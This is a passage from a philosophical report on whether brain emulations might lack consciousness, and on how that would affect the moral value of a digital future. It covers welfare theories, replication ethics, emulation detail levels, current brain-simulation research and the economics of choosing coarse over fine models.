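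Even if zombie emulations have this kind of standing, it may not make the future much more valuable. Respect for autonomy is a reason not to kill or coerce existing agents, but not obviously a reason to create more of them. So zombie emulations could have moral standing while *w*, the worth of an emulated life relative to a biological one, stayed at zero. Their standing would matter most if people discovered that the emulations were zombies and wanted to use the computers for something else, because switching the emulations off might be mass killing.

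### Satisfied desires and achievements

A *w* above zero is easier to defend if things can go well for a being that feels nothing, and some popular theories of welfare seem to allow this. On desire-based theories, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Many philosophers moved towards these theories because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers takes it to show that two beings with the same experiences can differ in well-being, for instance because one is deceived. This raises the question of why a being would need any experience to have welfare.

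It is also easier to show that a machine has desires than that it has feelings. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if we understand preferences by their role in explaining behaviour, digital minds can clearly have them, even if the question of machine consciousness remains open. A zombie emulation would have the same desires as its original, and it might satisfy many more of them in a virtual world.

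If any satisfied preference is good for its owner, welfare seems too easy to create. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose only wish is that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. On this view, a civilisation could fill the galaxy with value by mass-producing such minds, even if none of them felt any pleasure. Most desire theorists therefore want to restrict which desires count.

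The philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios shows what the restriction might be. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He doesn't enjoy it, doesn't listen, and doesn't think any good will come of it. He wants the radios on in a minimal sense, but it's hard to believe that his life goes better with each one. Quinn thought the man lacked a belief that what he was doing was worthwhile. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks he lacks any felt attraction to it. A zombie emulation of a cancer researcher would probably have the belief, since it would judge that curing cancer is important and could explain why, but it wouldn't have the felt attraction. So whether the emulation's success is good for it depends on whether Quinn or Smithies is right about what the man lacks.

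Chalmers takes a position between theirs. He thinks that desires without feeling can matter a great deal, but only in a conscious creature. He speculates that this is because consciousness allows things to be meaningful to a being. On this view, knowledge and friendship can be worth more than the experiences that come with them, but they would be worth nothing to someone who had no experiences.

Opponents can test this by imagining a zombie that gains a single, unchanging experience of a blank white field, unconnected with anything it does. If consciousness works as a switch, this experience makes the zombie's marriage and career good for it, which seems absurd. A defender can answer that the experience has to be connected with the zombie's projects, so that the zombie is aware of its marriage. This amendment is reasonable, but it abandons the simple idea that being conscious at all is enough.

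Intuitions about zombies are also inconclusive. Besides the choice between five zombies and one human, Chalmers considers whether to kill one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies. People disagree widely, and he says his own intuitions are unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he isn't certain that zombies don't matter. He adds that many people think a tree or a forest matters to some degree for its own sake, and if a tree can, it's hard to see why a zombie couldn't.

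Recent papers on artificial minds show the same disagreement. In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) reviews nine proposed criteria and finds a strong case for including some AIs that can't feel pleasure or pain. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems have well-being on desire-based and objective list theories even if they have no conscious experience. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that sentience should remain a requirement.

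### Does consciousness deserve its weight?

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that the experience requirement gives consciousness an importance it probably doesn't have. He assumes that the mind consists entirely of material processes. Since consciousness doesn't seem material when we introspect, he thinks a materialist must conclude either that it doesn't exist and only seems to, in which case nothing can depend on it, or that it exists but is quite unlike how it seems.

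If consciousness exists, it must be whatever process in our brains best fits our mistaken picture of it. Other creatures will have processes that resemble ours in some ways but not others, and past a certain point no further fact settles whether the resemblance is close enough. We would have to decide whether to call their processes "conscious", but it would be strange if a creature's moral status depended on how we decided to use a word.

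Kammerer also argues that if introspection is wrong about what pain is, people have much less reason to trust it about what pain is worth. They are unusually sure that pain is bad because they only have to attend to a pain to see that it is. He compares someone who thinks we must do whatever God wills and then learns that "God" is just a name for the whole of nature. That person no longer has that reason to obey, even though God, in a sense, does exist.

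Kammerer suggests that ethics could rest on desires instead, so that a pain would be bad because the creature wants it to stop. He would give more weight to sophisticated kinds of caring than to the simplest wants, but a faithful emulation cares in the same ways as its original. On this view, *w* would be close to 1, and replacing humanity with emulations would lose very little. The question of whether emulations are zombies might not even have a factual answer.

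Neither argument is strong enough to show that. Even if there is no fact about whether a borderline case such as a snail is in pain, there is certainly a fact about whether a person with a kidney stone is. This helps less with emulations, which might be borderline cases too. As for the evidence, people could be badly wrong about what pain is made of and still be right that it's bad, much as those who thought the Sun was a burning coal were right that it was hot. Kammerer anticipates this reply and says its defenders would have to explain why introspection is reliable on this one point. They may answer that they're surer that pain is bad than they are of any theory of introspection.

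Kammerer's case also depends on materialism, as he says himself. Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, can accept that experience is much as it appears. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience without fully rejecting Kammerer's starting point. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Kammerer maintains that the problem remains.

### Beauty that nobody sees

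On the views discussed so far, something has value only if it is good for someone. But some philosophers think that things like symphonies, cathedrals and proofs are good even if they benefit no one, and emulations would still produce these.

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that beauty has value even if nobody ever sees it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will see, one as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist. He was disagreeing with Henry Sidgwick, who had written in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature unless a human could possibly contemplate it.

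Moore's example is well designed, but his instruction to exclude any viewing of the beautiful world is hard to follow. Imagining that world means picturing it, and the picture is pleasant, so that pleasure may explain some of your preference. The comparison also can't show how much beauty is worth. Unseen beauty might break a tie between two otherwise equal worlds and still be outweighed by one person's toothache. By the end of the same book, Moore himself thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with that of enjoying beauty. In *Ethics* (1912) he went most of the way to Sidgwick's position and said that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

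A galaxy of zombie emulations would differ a little from Moore's deserted worlds, because the emulations would look at the paintings and discuss them intelligently. But if appreciation requires experience, none of them would appreciate anything. Similarly, if Mogensen is right that justification depends on how things consciously seem, the zombies would know none of the many truths in their libraries.

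If unseen beauty has value, the galaxy's beauty already had value before the emulations arrived. Bostrom's larger digital totals assume that the emulations surround the stars with solar collectors, which would block most of the starlight. Whether the emulations made the galaxy more beautiful overall would depend on what they built.

These goods don't belong in *wD* at all, since they aren't part of how any emulation's life goes. They need a term of their own:

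value = B + wD + G

where *G* is the value of beauty, knowledge and other things apart from anyone's welfare. *G* need not grow much with the population. A second copy of a symphony's score adds little to the first, and neither does a second discovery of the same theorem. So *G* could save the future from being completely worthless and still fall far short of what 10⁵⁸ good lives would have been worth, unless one unseen masterpiece is worth an enormous number of good lives.

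### If missing lives are no loss

People who care mainly about preventing suffering may prefer a galaxy full of zombies to one full of conscious emulations. For a negative utilitarian, who thinks that reducing suffering is all that matters, a world without experience can't be improved on. If only one life in a billion were miserable, a conscious digital civilisation would contain 10⁴⁹ miserable lives on Bostrom's larger estimate, while the zombie version would contain none.

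Less extreme versions give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. If one miserable life cancels out a hundred happy ones, the conscious civilisation is better than the empty one only when fewer than about one life in a hundred is miserable.

If emulations had any experiences, there is some reason to think they would suffer a lot. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose its whole reproductive future by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom draw the hopeful conclusion that engineers could design minds with a better balance, but an emulation is a copy of an evolved brain and would start with our balance. They also warn that owners might routinely delete outdated minds and replace them with better ones, which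 would mean huge numbers of short lives.

If everyone alive uploads painlessly and becomes a zombie, human suffering ends, so a strict negative utilitarian has to count the extinction of humanity as an improvement. Most people reject this implication. The milder views avoid it as long as most people's lives are good enough to outweigh the suffering in the rest.

Other people don't give suffering special weight, but see nothing good in creating people just so that they can be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson's well-known slogan was that we favour making people happy and are neutral about making happy people. On this view, if 10⁵⁸ happy emulations never exist, nobody is worse off, because there is nobody who missed out on those lives.

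The deaths from uploading would still be a loss. If scanning destroys the brain and the emulation feels nothing, everyone who uploads dies. If eight billion people uploaded with an average of forty years left to live, they would lose about 3 × 10¹¹ years of life. That would be the worst disaster in history, though tiny compared with 10⁵⁴ life-years. The loss would be much smaller if people uploaded only on their deathbeds, and uploading would kill no one if the scan left the brain unharmed.

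Uploaders might also miss out on a much longer subjective life. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. If a finer emulation would have been conscious, an uploader could have enjoyed fifty thousand years of subjective life in fifty calendar years. Since that person already exists, even someone with no interest in creating happy people has a reason to care which kind of emulation the uploader gets.

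Complete neutrality about creating happy people is hard to hold consistently. Suppose you could create nobody, Ann with a good life, or Ann with a wonderful life. If adding a happy person is always neutral, then creating Ann with either life is exactly as good as creating nobody. That would make the two lives equally good, but the wonderful one is plainly better. Defenders usually answer that creating Ann is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as creating nobody, because the options aren't fully comparable. They can then deny that an empty galaxy is worse than a happy one, though they can't say it's just as good.

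### Whether repeated lives add up

The loss is so large on the total view because that view counts every life in full, however similar the lives are. Emulations are easy to copy, and Hanson expects most of them to be copies of a few exceptional people. If the thousandth copy of a life is worth less than the first, the digital future is worth less than the total view implies, even if every emulation in it is conscious.

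Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, isolates the question with a thought experiment. Alice and several other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just time to scan them, and we can then run either *N* different people's lives or Alice's life *N* times. Each emulation runs in a sealed virtual world, and any random events come from a prepared list, so that all the Alices have exactly the same experiences. None of them knows about the others, and nobody outside will ever see them. (Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious. If they weren't, he says, they would presumably have no ethical weight.)

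If each life has value *V*, simple addition gives a total of *NV* for either *N* identical Alices or *N* different people. Since scanning one brain costs less than scanning *N*, we should then prefer the identical Alices. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a universe of a billion identical Alices is less good than creating one of a billion different people. He calls this view replication inferiority. On the stronger view he calls replication futility, running Alice's life again adds nothing.

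Inferiority would reduce the totals by an amount that depends on how fast value falls with each repeat. If each copy is worth half as much as the one before, a billion Alices are worth slightly less than twice as much as one. If the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, they are worth about 21 times as much as one.

One argument for futility comes from functionalism. If experience depends only on what information a system processes, it may make no difference how many systems process it. Kent adds that the systems are hard even to count, because you could divide every wire in a computer lengthwise and call the result several computers running in parallel. The Global Priorities Institute also leaves open how to weigh the number of subjects who share an experience against the number of experiences.

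The idea that repeating an experience adds nothing is much harder to believe about pain than about happiness. If two sealed computers contained identical people suffering identical agonies, most people would surely switch one off if they could. But if repetition adds nothing, doing so would be pointless, because the same agony would continue in the other computer. Someone could hold that repeated suffering adds up and repeated happiness doesn't, but they would need to explain the difference.

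Real emulations would lead different lives, because they wouldn't live in sealed worlds with a fixed script. Two copies of a programmer would go to different offices and make different friends. Just 193 independent yes-or-no differences could make 10⁵⁸ lives all distinct, so exact repetition is easy to avoid. Kent argues that avoiding it isn't enough. If one Alice sees a slightly different shade of red for a moment, that can hardly make her life worth a whole extra life, so nearly identical lives must add nearly as little value as identical ones.

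Applying this would require a measure of the distance between two lives and a way to discount lives that are close together. Kent shows why such closeness may be unavoidable in a large enough population. If the range of possible lives is limited in the right mathematical sense, then for any distance ε, however small, there is some population size at which at least two lives must be closer together than ε. He doesn't claim that humanity could ever reach that size.

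He also worries that such a measure might imply that a group of people with similar jobs and tastes is worth less than the same number of more varied people. One could reply that any two living humans are different enough to count in full, but then it's unclear why two copies of the same programmer with thirty years of separate memories shouldn't count in full too.

Suppose, for illustration, that only 10³⁰ lives are different enough to add value. The digital future is then worth at most 10³⁰ lives instead of 10⁵⁸. If the emulations are zombies and only 10¹⁶ people ever live on Earth, nearly all of that smaller value is still lost. But a full biological expansion would have room for 10³⁵ people, who might live all 10³⁰ kinds of life themselves. In that case, zombies spreading alongside them would not reduce the total value. The fewer distinct lives that can add value, the less we need emulations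 to live them.

### What a small worth amounts to

Setting repetition and *G* aside, suppose that zombie emulations have some welfare because of their desires or achievements, but far less than a person has. If there are no biological people, *B* is zero and only *wD* is left. On Bostrom's larger estimates, it comes to:

| Worth of one zombie emulation (*w*) | Value of 10⁵⁸ of them, in human lives | Compared with a full biological expansion |
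|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a person | 10⁵⁵ | 10²⁰ times as much |
| A trillionth of a person | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹¹ times as much |
| 10⁻²³ of a person | 10³⁵ | The same |
| 10⁻³⁰ of a person | 10²⁸ | A ten-millionth as much |
| Nothing | 0 | Nothing |

In the first row, the future has lost 99.9% of the value it appeared to have, and anyone who could have chosen conscious emulations instead has made a terrible mistake. But as with faint experiences, even a tiny *w* leaves an enormous amount of value, so the galaxy contains almost no value only if *w* is zero or extremely close to it.

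The range for *w* is less extreme if computers turn out to be less powerful. With Newberry's ratio of 10⁴ digital lives to each biological one, a zombie emulation has to be worth at least a ten-thousandth of a person for the digital future to match the biological one. Someone who values a zombie the same as a tree might well set *w* lower.

Many people who think a tree has some small worth don't believe that any number of trees could matter more than one human life. They may feel the same about zombies. If so, they can't express a zombie's worth as a fraction of a person's and multiply by 10⁵⁸, because with any positive fraction, enough zombies would outweigh a human life. They have to treat the two as different kinds of value, where no amount of the lesser kind can make up for a loss of the greater. That gives up the simple addition that produced the astronomical loss, though they could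 still add conscious lives together and regard a zombie galaxy as a disaster.

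## How closely an emulation would have to copy the brain

The worth of zombie emulations matters only if people build them, which may depend on how much of the brain the builders copy. Functionalists and their critics agree that a crude emulation might feel nothing, though many of the critics doubt that copying more detail would help. For anyone who gives functionalism some credence, the level of detail is the first thing the builders could get right or wrong.

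### Levels of detail

In May 2007 a group of neuroscientists, computing specialists and experts on brain scanning met in Oxford to discuss what emulating a human brain would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussion into a roadmap with eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list by one of the participants, John Fiala. Levels 1 and 2 represent whole functions or regions of the brain, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions. Sandberg and Bostrom give no computing cost for those three, but they estimate the others:

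| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second | Century-long lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 5 | Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 3 × 10⁵³ |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
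| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10³² |

The last column, which isn't from the roadmap, is the 10⁸⁵ operations that Bostrom thought computers across the reachable universe could perform, divided by the number of operations needed to run one emulation for a century.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power an emulation needs by multiplying the number of things the model tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, they divide the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, which are short stretches of cell with their own voltage. Each compartment takes about a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and tracks a hundred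 chemicals in each, so it needs a thousand times as many operations per second.

Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ digital lives allowed about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for each person, slightly less than level 4 needs, so it depends on a fairly coarse emulation being good enough. At level 6 the digital total is still enormous, but at level 9 it's about the same as the 2 × 10⁴⁵ biological people who could live in space at Newberry's density. At level 10 it's smaller than even Bostrom's biological estimate of 10³⁵. If experience required a copy of every molecule, conscious emulations might be possible in principle, but a digital future would hold no more lives than a biological one.

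### Which level is enough to act like a person?

Emulation below the level of atoms is impractical, so the roadmap relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. This is close to the property Seth suggests measuring in networks of neurons, where knowing finer details wouldn't improve predictions. Computer programs have scale separation, but turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies alter the large ones. The brain is somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. Stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it senses. This is a reason not to average neurons together, as level 3 does, but it doesn't show whether the model has to include anything smaller than a neuron.

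In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but that mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least level 4, and capturing everything neurons compute would probably take level 6 or deeper.

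The participants agreed less than this suggests, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4. They were also answering a question about brain activity and behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", in which the emulation has experiences like the original's, as a separate criterion of success, and they decline to examine it. The poll is therefore no evidence that level 4, 5 or 6 is enough for experience.

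The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, later complained in an interview that its roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and hardly at all with system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system (MIRI, *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014). A scan might show the size of a connection between two neurons but not how the connection will respond to the next signal. Koene thought researchers couldn't settle how much detail a model needs until they could work out such rules.

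*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that experts still disagree about whether copying neurons and their connections is enough, or whether a model must include individual molecules and their shapes. The report treats this as a strictly empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested answering it by building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, then simplifying it until the simplification has noticeable effects. That experiment is a good way to find out what behaviour depends on, but it is much less clear whether it would also reveal what experience depends on.

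### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use the roadmap's definition of an emulation, which requires it to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary wouldn't qualify. If asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

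*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets out minimum requirements for a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, use an accurate map of their connections, distinguish different types of cell, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. It must also represent each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a unit with no internal parts.

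A point neuron belongs at about level 4. An emulation could therefore meet this definition while leaving out all the currents and chemistry inside the cell, and people could honestly call it a brain emulation even if experience depended on what it left out. The researchers treat accuracy as a further question, and their report doesn't cover consciousness.

### How far the work has got

No existing model meets these standards for a human, and none fully meets them for any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues scored twelve landmark simulations from 0 to 3 on ten biological dimensions. None did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every simulation. According to the summary in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), the simulations are strong on how neurons connect, but researchers have done little to check the simulations' behaviour against real animals.

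Brain models can be compared by how many of the brain's neurons they include, how detailed each neuron is, and whether the wiring comes from a real brain. So far, models that are strong on one of these measures have usually been weaker on another.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published the first map of their connections in 1986. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm, divides its neurons into many compartments and includes fourteen types of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. Its virtual body has 96 muscles and moves in a realistic zigzag towards attractive chemicals. But the model includes only 136 neurons and reproduces little of the worm's other behavior.

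The worm also shows why a wiring map isn't enough. Researchers stimulated neurons in its head one at a time and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

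Larval zebrafish have around 100,000 neurons, and microscopes can record activity in about 80% of the brain, though only about once per second. Researchers have imaged the whole brain finely enough to trace its connections but are still correcting the resulting map. One group built a level 3 model of the circuit that keeps a fish in place in a current, in which each unit represents the average activity of many neurons. A robot running the model held its position in moving water using vision alone, which shows that a level 3 model can be enough for a single task.

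Researchers have mapped all of the fruit fly brain's neurons, about 140,000 in total. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 model that used the whole map. When its creators sent sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the network and roughly matched recordings from real flies as they fed. However, the model's neurons were simple, and most of them were inactive during the test. The model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

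Dueweke (2025) reported a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The neurons were much more realistic than the fly's, but most of the wiring can't have come from a map of a real mouse's connections, because the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely contains only 120,000 neurons.

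The compromise is most extreme for humans, where the model with the most neurons is in some ways the least like a particular brain. Schons describes this model, a simulation at Fudan University in China that had all 86 billion neurons and needed 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

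### What is missing for humans

Researchers have imaged about a cubic millimetre of human brain, 0.00007% of the whole, at the necessary resolution. They identified some 16,000 cells in it and have fully checked the tracing of 104 of these, all neurons. Recording the living brain is even harder. According to Schons, the best optical methods can follow a million neurons about twenty times per second. Following every human neuron at the speed he considers necessary would produce nearly a million times as much data.

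Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data, since nobody has the measurements to put into a model of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a human brain needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the roadmap's figure for level 4. Such estimates are rough. Their figure for a mouse rose from 10¹⁴ operations per second in one edition to between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ in the next.

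In 2026 a review led by Ruohan Zhang proposed a "measurement-defined emulation scale". According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the scale rates how faithful a copy of a person's brain can be by the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it and by whether researchers can keep them up to date. The number of simulated neurons matters less. Zhang and her colleagues expect a feasible copy to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical cells and circuits, and an MRI scan of the person's whole brain.

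Such an emulation might be very detailed but not very accurate. Its neurons could have realistic chemistry while much of their wiring was typical of people in general instead of copied from the volunteer. On a functionalist view, the result might be someone other than the volunteer, as with the incomplete scans Aaronson considers, but it could still be conscious. Whether a galaxy of emulations would lack moral value depends more on how detailed the model is than on how closely it matches a particular person.

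Progress is hard to forecast. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. Earlier expectations were too optimistic. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) quotes a researcher who wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating a nematode were still an open problem in 2020, and it was still open in 2025. An essay from the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) says that the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools but found several of its goals harder than expected. These failures are a reason to add some years to the new forecasts, but they don't show the forecasts are wrong, because researchers now have far better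 data than in 2005.

### Choosing the detail by testing

Nobody can say in advance which details matter, so Linssen and Koene (2025) propose in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* to find out by testing what the emulation can do. They use "fidelity" to mean how closely an emulation's behaviour matches the original person's. This report uses "match" instead, to avoid confusion with physical detail.

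Some of their tests measure activity in the simulated network, such as how often neurons fire and how their firing is correlated. Others are the kind psychologists give to people, such as finding a way through a maze, remembering a sequence of letters, or planning several moves ahead. An emulation would also have to recall the person's own memories. It should perform as the person does, so if the person is dyslexic, the emulation should be too. Designers would then look for the model that matches best within their budget.

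An emulation has many settings that affect each other. The computer advances the model in small time steps. Halving the step usually doubles the computation, but if the steps are too long, simulated neurons start firing in unison when they shouldn't. Designers can also reduce computation by merging the compartments that make up each simulated neuron or storing numbers less precisely. Several of these savings together might change a person's character, even if each is harmless by itself.

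Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging how well an emulation matches the original, and they leave the debate about consciousness outside their paper's scope. But a society that adopted their proposal would be tempted to treat a good score on the tests as proof that uploading was safe.

All the tests measure either an emulation's behaviour or the activity of its simulated neurons. They could reveal missing experience only if its absence changed that behaviour or activity. If experience depends on abilities such as memory and reasoning, the psychological tests are enough. If it depends on how neurons affect each other, the network tests would help. They would detect the replacement of a million neurons with a compact program, since there would be no firing left to compare. If experience depends on the hardware, or on chemistry that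 barely affects the firing, an emulation could pass every test without experiencing anything.

Linssen and Koene include a few tests from research on consciousness, such as understanding a film clip. These also test function, so a zombie emulation that matched the brain closely enough would pass them.

Trying to save computation makes the gap more dangerous. If two models match the person equally well, designers will choose the one that needs less computation, so they will tend to leave out demanding processes whose effects the tests don't measure. Linssen and Koene mention cell metabolism and the regulation of blood flow as processes whose effects on behaviour could be very hard to detect. Godfrey-Smith and Seth take seriously the idea that experience depends on processes of this kind. They doubt that simulating them would be enough, but a functionalist who thinks fine detail matters would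 at least want them in the model.

Asking an emulation whether life feels different after she moves from a coarse model of the brain to a fine one may not reveal whether she had experiences on the coarse one. After a year on the coarse model, she can only compare her present experience with her memories of that year. If the coarse model matched the fine one well, it stored much the same memories as the fine one would have, including a memory of a beautiful sunset. She would say that nothing had changed, whether or not the sunset had felt like anything.

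### Why the cheaper emulation may win

A computer that can run one emulation at level 6 can run a thousand at level 5. In Hanson's economy, where wages fall to the cost of hardware, a level 6 worker would cost a thousand times as much as a level 5 worker with the same skills. An employer could also use the saving to run one level 5 worker much faster. Linssen and Koene expect companies that host emulations to compete on speed, which would give fast emulations an advantage in business and trading.

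Better computers wouldn't remove this pressure. If the roadmap's trends hold, computing gets ten times cheaper roughly every four to six years, so level 6 would become affordable eleven to nineteen years after level 5. By then, level 5 would cost a thousandth of what it did when it first became affordable, and would still be a thousand times cheaper than level 6.

Sandberg and Bostrom think the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will know yet what is safe to leave out. The first people to upload might therefore be conscious and truthfully tell their families that uploading works. That testimony could mislead their grandchildren, who would upload into less detailed emulations that might not be conscious. Both kinds of emulation could still give the same results on every test.

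People who upload themselves have a stronger reason than their employers to pay for detail, because they want to be sure that they will have experiences at all. They gain nothing for themselves if a coarse model lets the same machine run 999 other people, but savings that would buy them a thousand years on the coarse model would buy only one year on the fine one. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer several levels at different prices, and they suggest legal minimum standards so that the poor don't end up with damaged minds. If lawmakers base the minimum on functional tests, however, it will protect people's abilities but not necessarily their experience.

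### A thousand coarse lives or one fine one

Suppose a civilisation has to choose between levels 5 and 6. It has a credence of 0.5 that level 5 emulations would be conscious and 0.9 that level 6 emulations would be. These credences are only for illustration. If its computers can support *N* lives at level 6, they can support 1,000*N* at level 5. The expected numbers of conscious lives are:

fine: 0.9 × N = 0.9N

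coarse: 0.5 × 1,000N = 500N

The coarse model yields more than 550 times as many expected conscious lives as the finer one. It would yield more unless the credence that coarse emulations are conscious fell below 0.0009. Anyone who starts with a credence of 0.5 and cares only about maximising the expected number of conscious lives should refuse any improvement that more than doubles the resources each emulation needs, because the improvement can at most double that credence, to 1.

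This reasoning, which favoured the digital route over the biological one, also favours the emulations that are more likely to be zombies.

To see what the civilisation would be risking, assume that if the coarse emulations are conscious, the fine ones are too. Then there are three possibilities:

| Which emulations are conscious | Credence | All coarse | All fine | 1% of computing for fine, the rest coarse |
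|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.5 | 1,000N | N | About 990N |
| Only the fine ones | 0.4 | 0 | N | 0.01N |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected conscious lives | | 500N | 0.9N | About 495N |

The chance that no emulation feels anything is 50% if every emulation is coarse and 10% if every emulation is fine. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a galaxy of emulations that feel nothing will choose the fine model.

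Ordinary caution about risk isn't enough to favor the fine model. Suppose each extra life adds less value than the last, so that total value rises with the square root of the number of lives. A thousand times as many lives would then be only about 32 times as good. The coarse model would still score 16, which is half of 32, while the fine model would score only 0.9. To prefer the fine model, you have to think that a thousand times as many lives would be less than 1.8 times as good.

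Some people do think something like that. If only 10³⁰ possible lives are different enough to add value, then *N*, which is about 3 × 10⁵⁰ at level 6, already far exceeds that number. The extra lives from coarser emulation would add nothing, and the only thing left to improve would be the chance that anyone is conscious.

Someone who is cautious but still cares about the number of lives has a better option in the last column, which reserves 1% of the computing for fine emulations. This gives up about 1% of the expected lives and cuts the chance of a galaxy with no conscious beings from 50% to 10%. If only the fine emulations turned out to be conscious, there would still be 3 × 10⁴⁸ of them. Somebody would have to enforce the reserve, because whoever controlled it could run a thousand times as many workers by switching to the coarse model, and nobody could detect the switch by asking the workers.

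Research could do better still, but learning whether level 5 is enough would add little. If the civilisation learned the truth before choosing, it would expect 500.4*N* conscious lives instead of 500*N*, because discovering that coarse emulations are zombies would leave it with only *N* fine ones. A pure maximiser would therefore have little reason to investigate.

But level 6 adds many details, and perhaps only one of them matters. Suppose experience requires a chemical signal that level 5 leaves out, and that including it takes 10% more computation. The civilisation could then run about 909*N* lives with a credence of 0.9 that they were conscious, for an expected total of 818*N* conscious lives. Even a pure maximiser should prefer that to 500*N*. So it would be far more useful to learn which details experience depends on than to copy everything at a finer level. Zanichelli and colleagues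 want to find out which details a faithful emulation needs by studying worms, fish and flies, where they can compare a model with the whole animal. Those experiments could identify the details that affect activity and behaviour, but we would need a theory of consciousness to work out which of them matter for experience.

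## Whether the expansion would be digital only and the error noticed

If the builders choose the wrong level of detail, the damage lasts only if emulations, rather than conscious beings, fill space and nobody notices the mistake while people can still correct it.

### Why the settlers might be digital

Andreas Hein, in the Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *Transcendence going interstellar* (2014), points out that emulations need no habitat or life support, so their starship could be far lighter than one for living people. They can also stay switched off until they arrive. Otherwise, a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would experience a forty-year voyage as forty thousand years.

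Later travellers might not need a ship at all. Hein imagines self-copying machines that go ahead and build a receiver, after which people at home could send minds as signals at the speed of light. He cites estimates that a description of a brain down to its molecules takes between 10²² and 10²⁷ bits. At the data rate he assumes, 3 × 10¹⁹ bits per second, sending one would take between six minutes and about a year. (He gives a range of an hour to ten years, but his own figures imply the shorter times.)

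Digital settlers could also multiply much faster. If a thousand biological colonists doubled their numbers every 25 years, they would take about 500 years to reach a billion. Emulations can double their numbers as often as they can double their computers, so if that took a year, they would reach a billion in about 20 years.

Uploading would also appeal to people who have no interest in space, because it might offer an escape from ageing, a backup in case of accidents, and surroundings they could change at will. Even if nine in ten people stayed biological and stayed at home, the remaining tenth could still fill the galaxy.

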